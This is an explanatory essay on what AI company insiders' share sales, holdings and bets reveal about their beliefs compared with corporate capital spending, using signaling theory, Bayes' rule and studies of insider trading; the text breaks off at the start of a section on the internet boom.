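# What AI insiders' personal financial choices reveal about their beliefs, compared with corporate capital spending

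## Why observers look beyond what AI companies say and spend

An AI insider is someone at an AI company or a major supplier, such as a chip maker, who may know things about the company and its technology that the public does not. The term covers founders, executives, directors, employees and recent employees. Insiders keep or sell the shares that came with their jobs, invest their savings, choose between job offers with different mixes of cash and shares, and occasionally bet money in public on how fast AI will advance. Economists use the term revealed preference for what people's choices, as opposed to their words, imply about what they want and believe. Insiders' personal financial decisions may therefore show how far they believe the forecasts that their companies publish.

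Observers look at insiders' personal financial choices because what AI companies say may be biased. Outsiders cannot easily judge how good the next generation of AI systems will be, so they rely on the people who build them. Those people profit when others expect rapid progress, because that expectation attracts investors, customers and recruits. Barfield (2025) reported in *Startups and academics clash*, an article for the news agency AFP, that many researchers regarded company leaders' talk of imminent superhuman AI as marketing spin. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint about the documents that companies publish with each new model. The post recommends reading them as advertising, because a release represents billions of dollars of spending and may attract billions more, though it grants that advertising can be true.

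An executive would make the same optimistic statement about AI whether or not he believed it. In April 2026 Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, said he strongly believed that, at least for Amazon, AI was not overhyped, there was no bubble and the returns would be attractive, according to Kiplinger's October 2026 collection *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble*. He may well be right, but he could hardly have said anything else if he had begun to doubt the spending after committing shareholders to it. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has said that his own company risks overextending itself. *AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous just to hype their…*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses evidence other than statements to defend the sincerity of AI companies' warnings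 about danger. It cites the money they spend on safety research and the fact that Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI issue no such warnings, which would be odd if warnings were simply good marketing.

Capital spending is a company's spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and the chips inside them. Observers treat it as stronger evidence than words because a company that builds a data center nobody needs loses the money. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (2026) puts the planned 2026 AI spending of five US companies at roughly $700 billion. The executives who approve such budgets can lose money too, since most of them hold their company's shares. Axios' *AI's bottomless pit problem* (2026) reports that SpaceX's shares fell to new lows in August 2026 as investors worried about its spending plans, and that Meta's were nearly $200 below their peak.

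Capital spending has a serious weakness as evidence of what any particular person believes, though, because executives are mostly spending other people's money. Adam Smith made this complaint about company directors in 1776, and *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) quotes him at the start of its analysis of the conflict between managers and owners. An executive who owns 1% of a company bears one cent of each dollar it wastes. *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) adds that managers gain from growth itself, through bigger budgets and higher pay. Jensen's example was the oil industry of the early 1980s, where companies with excess cash kept exploring even though the estimates he cited put the value of each dollar spent on exploration at anywhere from less than 60 cents to 90 cents. AI companies increasingly spend lenders' money as well.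 *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (Bank for International Settlements, 2026) reports that the largest US technology companies issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025 and arranged further borrowing through separate entities that own data centers and lease them out. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) notes that pension funds, insurers, private lenders and banks hold the debt. Some of it will outlast everyone who approved it. *AI's debt bill* (Rijo, 2026) describes Meta bonds that run to 2065 and a 100-year note from Alphabet, Google's parent. Jensen thought debt usefully disciplined managers, because lenders can take a company that misses its payments to bankruptcy court, but a successful bond sale is still better evidence of the lenders' confidence than of the executives'.

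Fear of falling behind can lead a company to spend as much as confidence in AI would. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google, told analysts in 2024 that underinvesting was a far greater risk than overinvesting, and Axios' *Tech's AI message to Wall Street* (2024) adds that executives expected to find other uses for any spare data centers. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, made a similar argument in an interview covered by Fortune (2025). He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly would be riskier if superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, turned out to be three years away. By this reasoning, an executive who gives early superintelligence a 20% chance may approve the same data center as a colleague who is sure of it. The venture capital firm Sequoia, in *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, calls this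 motive defense and thinks overbuilding may be perfectly rational for companies that can absorb the losses. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress* presents a bleaker formal model, in which companies invest as much as they can just to stay ahead of competitors and most of the investments fail to pay off. More basically, a company's budget may not reflect any single belief. Jensen and Meckling warned against treating a firm as a person with intentions, since its behavior is the outcome of many people's conflicting aims.

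### Four beliefs that are easy to confuse

"Believing in AI" can mean at least four things, and a financial choice may be evidence for only one of them.

- Belief in progress: AI capabilities will keep improving as developers train larger systems with more computing power and data.
- Belief in profits: AI will earn large profits for somebody.
- Belief in the company: this particular company will be among the winners.
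- Belief in the price: the company's shares are worth more than buyers will pay for them today.

Amodei has separated progress from profits more clearly than most executives. He told an interviewer that very large revenues might follow the arrival of powerful AI after one year or two, or conceivably five, though he doubted it would take that long. Because of this lag, he warned, building data centers too fast could be "ruinous" even if the forecast of capabilities was nearly right, as Fortune (2026) reported. A condition in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) shows why. For AI spending to pay, each year's results must satisfy

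AI revenue ≥ (capital spending ÷ useful life of the equipment) + running costs + (cost of capital × capital invested).

A hypothetical company spends $100 billion on a data center, pays $10 billion a year to run it, and must earn 10% a year on the capital. If the equipment lasts five years, the company needs $40 billion of revenue a year: $20 billion to recover the purchase cost, $10 billion for running costs and $10 billion for the return on capital. If the equipment lasts only three years, it needs about $53 billion a year. Rapid progress can shorten the equipment's life, because better chips may make the old ones uneconomic to run. A person can therefore be nervous about profits because they expect very fast progress.

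Even if the AI industry profits, the company an insider works for may not. In Kiplinger's collection, Zuckerberg compares AI to the railroads and to the fiber-optic cables of the dot-com years, which proved very valuable after many of the companies that built them had gone bankrupt. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said there that he was worried about the world's plans for computing power but not about OpenAI's. OpenAI competes for capital, so he would want investors to hear this. Sequoia's essay suggests that the builders could also lose out because competition between Microsoft, Amazon and Google should push down the price of using AI models. Much of the benefit would then go to the startups that buy from them.

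Of these beliefs, belief in the price bears most directly on a decision to sell, and people can lack it while holding all the others. Suppose an engineer at an AI company owns shares that buyers will take at $100 each. She has no doubt that AI will keep improving and expects it to earn somebody a fortune. She thinks her employer has a 55% chance of coming out ahead, in which case a share will be worth $140. Otherwise it will be worth $30. By her estimates, a share is worth about $90 on average, so she sells. Her sale shows only that she is less optimistic than the buyers, and it is not evidence against AI progress or even against the company. Keeping shares is not proof of belief in progress either. A colleague who expects progress to stall has a reason to keep his shares for now if he thinks enthusiastic buyers will first push the price to $130.

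In Bank of America's survey of November 2026, a record net 38% of fund managers said that companies were overinvesting in AI. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*, argues that such numbers do not mean AI is worthless and compares the present with 1996, when parts of the internet were wildly overvalued and others undervalued.

### How insiders come to own shares

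A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Most insiders got theirs on different terms from outside investors. Founders receive shares at a price close to zero when they set up the company, and employees receive them as part of their pay, usually through stock options or restricted stock units (RSUs). A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the option is granted. If that price is $10 and the share is worth $100 when the employee uses the option, the employee gains $90. If the share never rises above $10, the option is worthless. An RSU is a promise to deliver a share once the employee has met certain conditions. The employee pays nothing for the share, so an RSU keeps some value even when the share price falls.

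Both forms normally vest, meaning that the grant becomes the employee's own over time. A common US schedule runs for four years, with nothing vesting during the first, and an employee who leaves early forfeits whatever has not vested. Private companies often add a second condition to RSUs, so that employees receive the shares only after the company goes public or is acquired. They do this because US law treats the value of delivered RSU shares as wages, and employees would otherwise owe income tax on shares they could not sell to pay it.

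An insider can build up a fortune in one company's shares without deciding to invest in it, so owning the shares is weak evidence that the insider thinks they are worth their price. The insider's decision to keep or sell them when free to do so is better evidence, but insiders at private companies go for long periods without being able to sell.

A private company's shares do not trade on an exchange, so they have no daily price and few ready buyers. The company usually controls who may buy them as well. In a notice published nine months before its listing, Anthropic (2026) said that any sale of its shares without its board's approval was void and that it would not recognize the buyer as a stockholder. The rule also barred sales to special purpose vehicles, which pool investors' money to buy a stake. According to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026), most startups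 require board approval for transfers of common stock, the kind that employees generally hold, and many keep a right of first refusal, which lets the company or its existing investors buy the shares on the terms an outsider has offered. The main way out is a tender offer, in which holders can sell some of their shares at a set price. An employee who sold nothing in a year without a tender offer may have had no chance to sell.

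A stock-market listing changes this in stages. In an initial public offering (IPO), the company sells new shares to the public and keeps the money. Existing holders may also sell some of their shares and keep the proceeds, as described on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company had to file before its offering. Not every company allows this. Existing holders sold nothing in the 2026 offerings of SpaceX and the chip maker Cerebras, as The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* noted. Holders who don't sell in the offering must usually wait for the end of a lock-up. This agreement bars insiders from selling for a set time after the listing, customarily 180 days. The restrictions may lift in steps. Anthropic's amended filing of November 10 gave a series of later dates on which more restricted stock might become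 eligible for resale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026).

After that, insiders can sell at a public price on most trading days, subject to the company's own trading rules and the law against trading on private information. Many senior insiders use a 10b5-1 plan, a schedule of trades fixed in advance, which protects them from charges of breaking that law. Outsiders also learn more, because directors, officers and large holders of a listed US company must report their trades on a public document called Form 4. Ordinary employees don't have to report theirs, so the people who work most closely with the models can often sell without outsiders noticing.

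### The choices that can serve as evidence

Share sales by executives and directors of listed companies are the best-documented of insiders' financial choices. At private companies, the closest equivalent is the choice of whether to sell shares in a tender offer, and how many. An IPO presents another such choice to any shareholder the company allows to sell. All of these choices show most directly what insiders think of the share price, and their other beliefs can only be inferred from that.

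Other choices reflect different beliefs. A researcher who puts personal savings into a broad range of AI and chip companies is betting that the industry will be profitable, without having to pick a winner. Someone who accepts shares in one AI company instead of more cash or a rival's shares is betting on that company, though often with few alternatives. Public bets, and trades on prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, can come closest to testing belief in AI progress alone. A bet that an AI system will pass a particular test by a particular date pays the same whether or not any company profits from the system.

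## What makes a signal costly to fake

Economists call talk cheap when it has no direct effect on anyone's gains or losses. Listeners can still learn from it if the speaker has no reason to lie. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, who is applying to a company that has a demanding job and an easy one. Only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. If high ability would leave her bored in the easy job and low ability would leave her overwhelmed in the demanding one, she will describe herself truthfully and the company can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the company will learn nothing from the claim.

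Farrell and Rabin also describe a case in between. Sally wants to seem a little more capable than she is, because pay rises with ability, but she doesn't want a job she can't do. The company can't trust a precise claim, since she would inflate it, but it can trust a rough one such as "above average" if exaggerating by a whole category would get her a job that is too hard for her. The greater the conflict of interest, the rougher the claims must be to stay believable.

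The head of an AI company who talks to investors is much like the Sally who wants the better-paid job regardless, since he gains from their optimism whether or not he shares it. His claims are slightly more credible than hers because he will need the same investors next year, and having misled them could hurt him. An entry in the New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, also called *Cheap Talk*, lists ways to learn more from a biased expert, including longer discussion, advice from additional experts, or a contract with the expert. A public bet is a simple contract of this kind.

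### Spence's condition

A costly signal is an action that costs less for someone who holds a belief than for someone who does not. In the standard model, from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), abler applicants are worth 2 to an employer and less able ones are worth 1, but the employer cannot tell them apart. In the model, education teaches applicants nothing useful. Each unit of it costs the less able applicants 1, in money and effort, and the abler ones 1/2.

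The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else, so qualifying raises pay by 1. Qualifying costs a less able applicant y*, so he won't do it if y* is above 1. It costs an abler applicant y*/2, so she will qualify if y* is below 2. So if the requirement is between one and two units, all the abler applicants qualify and none of the less able do. At 1.5 units, an abler applicant gains 0.25 by qualifying, while a less able one would lose 0.5.

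Education can signal ability only if it costs less able applicants more than abler ones. If it cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing however high the cost. Even a difference may not be enough, because the costs must also fall in the right range. In one of Spence's examples, applicants can get only one or three units of education. Less able applicants can get one unit without loss, and three units cost an abler applicant 1.5 for a gain of 1, so nobody can use education to stand out. Spence also found that everyone may get a qualification because employers assume that people without it are less able, which makes it a standard job requirement that provides no evidence of ability.

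For AI insiders, the hidden fact is what they believe. Suppose two engineers at the same company each own shares worth $1 million. One expects the shares to rise by 20% over the next year, and the other expects a 40% fall. Either can post optimistic predictions online for free. But if they keep their shares, the believer expects to gain $200,000 and the doubter expects to lose $400,000. The doubter will normally sell, unless someone rewards her for looking confident.

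Such rewards can be large for people at the top of a company. Suppose a founder who owns $2 billion of shares publicly buys another $1 million, although he too privately expects a 40% fall. He expects to lose $400,000 on the purchase. If the news lifts the share price by 1%, he can recover that loss by selling $40 million of his older shares, or 2% of his holding. Faking confidence is therefore still worthwhile for him, even though the purchase costs a doubter more than a believer.

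Spence used "signal" only for things that people can change about themselves, and called fixed characteristics such as age "indices". A founder's original shareholding is closer to an index, since it came with starting the company, but what the founder later does with the shares is a signal. In Spence's model, employers saw how productive people turned out to be after each round of hiring, and revised what they inferred from the qualification. Observers of AI companies mostly lack this feedback, and may have to wait years to find out whether an insider who sold was right about the company.

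### The founder who keeps a large stake

Leland and Pyle (1977), in *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation*, showed how this kind of signal could work when a founder raises money. In their model, a founder has a project that costs K to set up, and he knows its expected value but outside investors do not. Investors can't rely on his word, because founders of bad projects would make the same claim. If investors paid an average price for every project, founders of bad ones could sell their whole stake at a profit. Bad projects might then become so common that good ones could not raise money.

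Investors can, however, see what fraction of the shares the founder keeps, which Leland and Pyle call α. Keeping shares is costly to him because he dislikes risk. If he sold them, he could buy a broad spread of investments whose separate risks partly cancel out, and he would do exactly that if investors already knew what the project was worth. Since they don't know, he has a reason to keep more. They take a larger stake as evidence of a better project and pay more for the shares he does sell. He raises his stake until the benefit of a slightly larger one equals its cost:

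(1 − α) × μ′(α) = b × Z × α

On the left, μ′(α) is how fast investors' estimate of the project's value rises with the fraction he keeps, α. He benefits from a higher estimate only on the fraction he sells, 1 − α. The right side is the burden of the extra risk. It grows with his risk aversion, b, the amount he already holds, and the project's specific risk, Z, which is the part of its variance unrelated to the overall market.

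Leland and Pyle then require investors' estimates to be right. If investors overestimated projects at some level of α, they would lose money and stop paying so much. If they underestimated them, rival investors would offer founders better terms. Only one schedule survives:

μ(α) = (1 + r)K + λ − bZ[ln(1 − α) + α]

Here μ(α) is the expected value of the project when the founder keeps a fraction α, r is the safe interest rate, and λ is the market's ordinary adjustment for risk. The expression in square brackets is negative for any stake above zero, so the last term adds value.

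For example, a project might cost $100 million, with bZ at $50 million and r and λ set to zero for simplicity. Investors would infer that the project is worth $100.3 million if the founder keeps 10% of the shares, $109.7 million if he keeps 50%, and $170.1 million if he keeps 90%. They learn almost nothing from a small stake, and the most from the difference between a large stake and a very large one.

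To draw these conclusions, investors have to know b and Z. Leland and Pyle prove that, for a project of a given value, a founder keeps a smaller stake if he is more averse to risk or if the project is riskier. The same stake is therefore stronger evidence from a cautious founder. If the founder hardly minds risk, so that bZ is $5 million instead of $50 million, a 90% stake implies a value of only $107 million. Leland and Pyle also assume that the founder knows the project's average value exactly, chooses his stake freely and in public, and cares only about risk and return. Few AI founders fit that description. For example, a founder who wants to stay in control of the company may keep the same stake even if he thinks much less of its prospects.

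The founders in this model keep more shares than they would if investors could take them at their word, because they use the extra shares to convince investors. An ordinary employee has no such audience, since her sale won't move the price and outsiders will probably never hear of it. If they do, her choice is clearer evidence of her beliefs than a founder's would be, because she had no reason to impress anyone.

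### How far a choice should change an observer's mind

Bayes' rule is the standard way to turn a piece of evidence into a change of opinion. It is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the observer's odds that the claim is true before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are those odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

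Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of insiders who believe in their company sell some shares at the first opportunity, and 90% of those who doubt it do the same. An observer starts with even odds that an insider is a believer. If the insider sells, the likelihood ratio is 80/90, or 0.89, and the probability that she believes falls from 50% to 47%. If the percentages were reversed, perhaps because believers had built up larger holdings, a sale would raise the probability to 53%. A sale is weak evidence in either case because nearly everyone sells something. Keeping every share is more informative. In the original example, 20% of believers and 10% of doubters do so, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability to 67%.

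How much insiders sell may distinguish believers from doubters better than whether they sell. If 5% of believers and 30% of doubters sell nearly all their shares, a near-total sale has a likelihood ratio of one sixth, which lowers an observer's probability that the seller is a believer from 50% to 14%.

The University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule* warns against confusing the two kinds of probability, a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. In the first example, 90% of doubters sell, but only 53% of sellers are doubters. The rule doesn't supply the starting percentages. Two observers may disagree about what share of believers sell, and the rule determines only how each should reason from their own figures.

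Several sales add up to strong evidence only if the sellers acted for separate reasons. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that insiders at a company generally believe in it, and then ten of them sell, each sale having a likelihood ratio of 0.89. If the ten decided independently, the observer's estimate should fall to about 24%. If they all sold because the company had just opened its first tender offer in two years, the ten sales together provide little more evidence than one.

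### The optimism that a holding implies

An engineer may own a tiny fraction of one percent of her employer and still have most of her savings in its shares. For her, the relevant number is the share of her own wealth that she keeps in the company, w, rather than Leland and Pyle's α. The economist Robert Merton worked out in 1969 how large w should be. The investment firm Elm Wealth gives his rule in *What Our Market Return Forecasts Really Mean* (2017):

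w = expected excess return ÷ (γ × σ²)

The expected excess return is how much more the investor expects to earn each year from the stock than from a safe investment. Volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the stock's yearly return, and γ measures the investor's aversion to risk. Elm considers values of γ between 2 and 4 reasonable for most investors. If she holds a fraction w of her wealth in the stock, the variance of her portfolio is w²σ², and she treats this risk as a penalty of ½γw²σ² on her yearly return. Moving slightly more money into the stock raises her expected return in proportion to the excess return and raises the penalty in proportion to γσ²w, so she should stop when the excess return equals γσ²w.

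By the same rule, someone who has freely chosen to keep a fraction w of their wealth in one stock must expect an excess return of γσ²w. Elm's *When a $10 Million Tax Break Isn't Worth the Wait* (2026) puts the average volatility of Palantir, Tesla and Nvidia over the previous two years at 58%, so 60% is a fair round number for AI companies' shares. The table gives the implied excess return in percentage points a year.

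| Share of wealth in the stock | γ = 2, σ = 60% | γ = 2, σ = 50% | γ = 4, σ = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 5 | 14 |
| 25% | 18 | 12.5 | 36 |
| 50% | 36 | 25 | 72 |
| 90% | 65 | 45 | 130 |

Suppose an engineer has $1 million, including $900,000 in her employer's shares. She sells $400,000 of the shares and puts the money in the bank. If γ is 2, σ is 60% and she now wants half her wealth in the company, she still expects the shares to beat her bank account by about 36 percentage points a year, even though a newspaper might well describe selling 44% of her shares as a loss of faith. Elm's 2026 article assumes a margin of just 3 points for the stock market as a whole.

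These expected returns are averages, and a few enormous gains pull them up. The median growth rate is lower by about ½σ², or 18 points a year when volatility is 60%. A person with γ = 2 who keeps a quarter of her wealth in the shares may therefore think they are as likely to trail cash as to beat it, and hold them for the small chance of a very large gain.

Elm Wealth also considered the case of a 26-year-old client who had sold his AI startup to OpenAI for shares then worth $7.5 million. Elm changed identifying details, including the buyer's name, so the case is best read as an illustration. If he waited three more years to sell, up to $10 million of his gains would be exempt from a 23.8% federal tax. Elm assumed that he had a neutral view of OpenAI and expected its shares to return 8.5% a year, an ordinary reward for their risk, when safe investments returned 4%. With a γ of 2.5 and volatility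 of 50%, he would do best to sell about 70% of the shares immediately and give up the tax break on them.

By Merton's rule alone, those assumptions would justify keeping only about 7% of his wealth in OpenAI, and the tax break is the main reason to keep more. So someone who sells half of such a holding may be more optimistic than the market. But the best amount to sell is sensitive to the inputs, and at 40% volatility it falls to 48%. Elm added that selling just 35% would capture about 80% of the benefit, in case the employee worried about how a larger sale would look to his employer.

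### Why executives discount their own shares

Hall and Murphy (2000), in *Stock Options for Undiversified Executives*, measured how much a lack of diversification matters to people paid in their own company's stock. They estimated how much safe cash an executive would accept in place of a stock option that he can neither sell nor hedge, when much of his wealth is already in the company. They assumed he has ordinary market expectations and no private information, so his opinion of the company does not affect the results.

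In one of Hall and Murphy's calculations, a company grants a ten-year option that it could have sold to an outside investor for $16.55. An executive with a risk aversion (γ) of 2 and half his wealth in company stock values the option at 63.5% of that price, while one with a γ of 3 and two thirds of his wealth in the stock values it at 21%. Ordinary shares lose less of their value than options. The less cautious executive would be equally happy with $300,000 in cash or $375,000 in restricted stock. Hall and Murphy assumed a volatility of 30%, about half that of the companies Elm compared with OpenAI, so the discounts at AI companies are probably larger. An insider who chooses shares over cash equal to their market value is therefore either unusually relaxed about risk or more optimistic than the market.

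Executives also exercise their options early for the same reason. An investor who could freely trade an option on a stock that pays no dividends would never exercise it before it expired, because selling the option would bring in more. The executives in Hall and Murphy's model cannot sell their options, so after the share price rises they often exercise them and sell the shares to lock in the gain. Even with no bad news about the company, the more cautious executive has roughly a 50% chance of doing so within four years, and the less cautious one has an 18% chance.

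### When the implied return is wrong

The implied-return calculation works only if the insider chose how much to keep. An employee with 90% of her wealth in shares that a lock-up bars her from selling may not expect anything like 65 points a year. Vesting also distorts the numbers, because an employee who sells every share she is allowed to sell may have as many again due to vest over the next two years. She would appear to have exited completely but still be heavily exposed to the company.

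Taxes discourage sales, since a founder whose shares cost him almost nothing owes tax on nearly the whole price. The investment writer Swedroe says that avoiding capital gains tax is a major reason people hold too much of one stock, and he lists several ways to reduce the risk without an ordinary sale. A holder can put shares into an exchange fund, which pools many people's large holdings and gives each person a stake in the pool. He can also use a prepaid forward contract to get cash now for shares he will deliver later. An insider who has done either may still appear to own a large stake while bearing much less of its risk. Hall and Murphy noted that companies forbid executives to bet against their own stock by selling it short, and that related hedging deals existed but were not widespread when they wrote.

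Founders may also keep shares for the votes that come with them. A founder who would lose control of his company by selling has a reason to keep his shares even if he thinks they are overpriced.

Under Merton's rule, losing half one's wealth is equally serious for a millionaire and a billionaire, which is doubtful for the very rich. A founder with $10 billion could lose 90% of it and live as before. If his γ is in effect 0.2, keeping 90% of his wealth in the company implies that he expects an excess return of only about 6.5 percentage points. Plans to give money away have a similar effect. A cause with many donors can bear more risk than one family, so someone who intends to donate most of her shares may reasonably keep them without being especially optimistic. If she later sells some to pay for a grant, the sale isn't evidence that she doubts the company's prospects.

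### Questions to ask about each signal

Observers can compare very different financial choices by asking the same questions of each.

- Whose money is at risk? People who lose their own money bear the full cost of being wrong.
- How large is the amount relative to the person's wealth? A $1 million purchase is a serious commitment for most engineers and a trivial one for a billionaire.
- Did the person choose freely? A lock-up, a tax bill or a trading plan from the previous year may explain a decision better than any current belief does.
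- Can the person reverse it? Someone who can sell tomorrow needs to be confident only until tomorrow, although a person who has that chance every day for years and never takes it provides much stronger evidence.
- Can outsiders see it? They must see a choice to learn from it, but an insider who knows that they are watching has a reason to put on a show.
- What other motives could explain it? The more reasons a doubter has to make the same choice as a believer, the closer the likelihood ratio is to 1.

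The money a company puts into capital spending belongs mostly to shareholders and lenders, so an executive's own exposure is modest even when the sums are huge. Suppose a company worth $3 trillion spends $50 billion on data centers that nobody needs, and its market value falls by the same amount. An executive whose whole fortune is in the company's shares loses 1.7% of it. Keeping those shares puts his entire fortune at risk, so it may be better evidence of what he believes than his decision to build. The difference in risk is smaller if the waste makes investors lose faith in the company altogether.

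Boards are formally free to spend less, but competition limits that freedom. Capital spending may have become like Spence's uninformative qualification, which everyone acquires because others would think the worst of anyone without it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95% of boards that believe in rapid AI progress approve a large budget, as do 80% of boards that doubt it. An observer who initially sees a 50% chance that a board believes in rapid progress would raise that estimate to only 54% after an approval but lower it to 20% after a refusal. On these assumptions, a company that cut its budget would reveal much more about its board's beliefs than one that kept spending.

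Once a company has spent money on capital projects or is bound by contract to spend it, that decision is harder to reverse than most personal choices. A company cannot easily turn a half-empty data center back into cash, whereas an insider can sell listed shares in minutes once the company's rules allow it. A company can still shrink a plan it has only announced. Borrowing adds less to the signal than one might expect. Leland and Pyle argue that debt cannot serve as a signal when transactions are cheap, because a founder with a poor project can borrow as much as a founder with a good one and offset the debt by lending on his own account.

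Companies report their capital spending publicly, so they could spend to impress investors. But investors reacted badly to Meta's and SpaceX's spending plans in 2026, which makes that motive less likely. Capital spending is also more direct evidence of belief in AI's progress and profits than share sales are, because whether a data center is worth building depends on how much customers will pay to use AI. It depends hardly at all on whether the company's shares are overpriced, except that a high share price makes money easier to raise.

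## What earlier studies found when they checked insiders' own money

The examples so far have used invented figures for how believers and doubters behave, but real data exist for listed companies. Economists have used Form 4 reports of insiders' share trades to test whether insiders trade on what they know. If they do, the shares they buy should later outperform similar shares, and the shares they sell should underperform. The evidence is good for purchases but much weaker for sales.

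### Why purchases reveal more than sales

In *Are Insider Trades Informative?*, Lakonishok and Lee (2001) analyzed just over a million insider trades made between 1975 and 1995 at companies on the three main US stock exchanges. Each April they sorted companies by whether managers had mostly bought or mostly sold over the previous six months. Over the next year, shares in companies with heavy buying returned 7.8 percentage points more than shares in companies with heavy selling. Insiders tend to buy shares in small and cheaply priced companies, which did well in those decades anyway, and adjusting for this reduced the gap to 4.8 points.

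Nearly all of the useful information came from purchases. Companies whose managers had mostly sold returned 16.6% over the following year, while companies where no manager had traded returned 16.7%. Lakonishok and Lee also looked at cases where at least three insiders traded large amounts, almost all in the same direction. Even when those insiders were selling, the shares did no worse than others. This is probably because managers mostly sell to spread their risk. In an average year they sold $8 billion of stock and bought only $1.7 billion, not counting shares they got by exercising options. A manager has few reasons to put his savings into the company that already pays his salary, other than expecting a profit.

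Insiders' purchases predicted returns mainly at small companies. After a strong buying signal, small companies' shares returned about 7.3 percentage points more than expected over the next year. For large companies, the extra return was only 1.3 points, which may have been due to chance. Lakonishok and Lee thought insiders at a large technology company such as Microsoft were much less likely to have an edge over other investors. The listed companies that spend the most on AI today are far larger than Microsoft was then.

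Insiders also sold most heavily after prices had risen. The companies with the heaviest selling had returned 40% over the previous year, against 14% for those with the heaviest buying. If AI shares have soared, we would expect insiders to sell heavily whatever they think of the technology. Selling across the whole market may be a better warning, since Lakonishok and Lee found that the market returned over 10 percentage points a year more when insiders as a group were optimistic than when they were pessimistic. But two decades contain only a few major market swings, and the effect was weaker for large companies.

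Jeng, Metrick and Zeckhauser (2003), in *Estimating the Returns to Insider Trading*, measured how much insiders earned on their trades. They built two hypothetical funds from 558,229 open-market trades by officers and directors between 1975 and 1996. One fund held every share insiders bought and the other every share they sold, each for six months after the trade. The researchers chose six months because insiders must hand over any profit from buying and selling within that time. The purchase fund returned 26.3% a year, while the market returned 15.6%. After adjustments for the kinds of company insiders favor, it still beat comparable investments by 0.52 to 0.68 percentage points a month. The sale fund returned 15.9% a year, and none of the three adjustment methods showed that insiders had avoided losses by selling.

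The timing of the profits limits what they reveal about belief in AI. About a quarter of the purchase fund's advantage came within five days of the trade and half within a month, and the shares stopped outperforming after six months. Jeng and colleagues suggest that the buyers had a good sense of what was about to happen at their companies, though other investors who copied them may also have pushed prices up. A director could buy because next month's sales figures are good, without any opinion about what AI will be able to do in 2030. Seniority does not seem to matter much either, since chief executives, chairmen and presidents earned no more on their purchases than other officers and directors.

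Jeng and colleagues did not find that insiders' purchases earned significantly higher returns at small companies than at large ones. This conflicts less with Lakonishok and Lee's earlier study than it seems to. Jeng and colleagues measured what insiders earned from the day of the trade and gave large trades more weight, while Lakonishok and Lee measured what an outsider could learn afterwards. For purchases in large companies alone, Jeng and colleagues also could not rule out that the profits were luck.

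### Separating routine trades from the rest

Insiders' sales might look uninformative only because a few informative ones are mixed in with many that aren't. Cohen, Malloy and Pomorski (2012), in *Decoding Inside Information*, tested this idea on trades from 1986 to 2007. They considered only insiders who had traded in each of the previous three years. They classed those who had traded in the same calendar month in all three years as routine traders, and the rest as opportunistic.

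In one example, two directors of a large company, disguised as ABC Inc., sold shares in 1997. Mr. Smith, who traded every April, sold that April, and the shares rose 3.2% over the following month. Mr. Johnson, whose trades followed no pattern, sold in December. The company then warned that it was still losing customers, news broke that a state government was investigating it, and the shares fell 12.6% in a month.

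The difference was similar in the rest of the sample, where an investor who bought what opportunistic insiders bought and bet against what they sold would have earned 0.82% a month beyond the usual rewards for risk, while copying routine traders the same way would have earned nothing. This calculation gave large companies more weight, so small companies did not drive the result. In a separate test, opportunistic sales lowered the next month's expected return by 0.78 percentage points relative to other insider trades, while routine sales had no effect. The pattern was similar before 2000, when 10b5-1 plans did not yet exist.

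The finding about sales is less secure than the one about purchases. Later researchers have argued that the gap in returns between opportunistic and routine sales in the study's portfolio tests comes largely from good returns after routine sales. If so, opportunistic sellers did not avoid large losses, and their sales are weaker evidence of pessimism than they appear from the headline figure.

The method will also misclassify some trades, according to Cohen and colleagues, and it covers only about a third of them because most came from insiders without a long enough record. An executive who first sells shares when an AI company lists in 2026 will not have such a record until 2029. Observers want to know whether a sale was discretionary, meaning that the insider chose its size and timing freely and recently, and a break from the insider's own habits is a reasonable clue.

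The most informative trades came from opportunistic insiders who lived near the company and were not its chief executive, finance chief or chairman. These insiders had typically been connected with the company for longer than others. The most senior people may know as much but hesitate to trade on it because regulators and shareholders watch them more closely, though some still do. The method classed Enron's Kenneth Lay and Jeff Skilling as opportunistic traders, and both later faced insider-trading charges. Opportunistic trading also made action by the US securities regulator more likely. Personal sales can therefore reveal that an executive privately doubts what they tell the public, though the average sale reveals little.

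### What insiders did in the internet boom

An insider who can foresee next month's results may still be wrong about a whole industry. Schultz and Zaman (2001), in *Do The Individuals Closest To Internet Firms Believe They Are Overvalued*, looked for signs that insiders had privately recognized the internet boom as a bubble. They asked whether internet companies were rushing to go public to win market share before their rivals did, or because their owners wanted to sell while prices were irrationally high.

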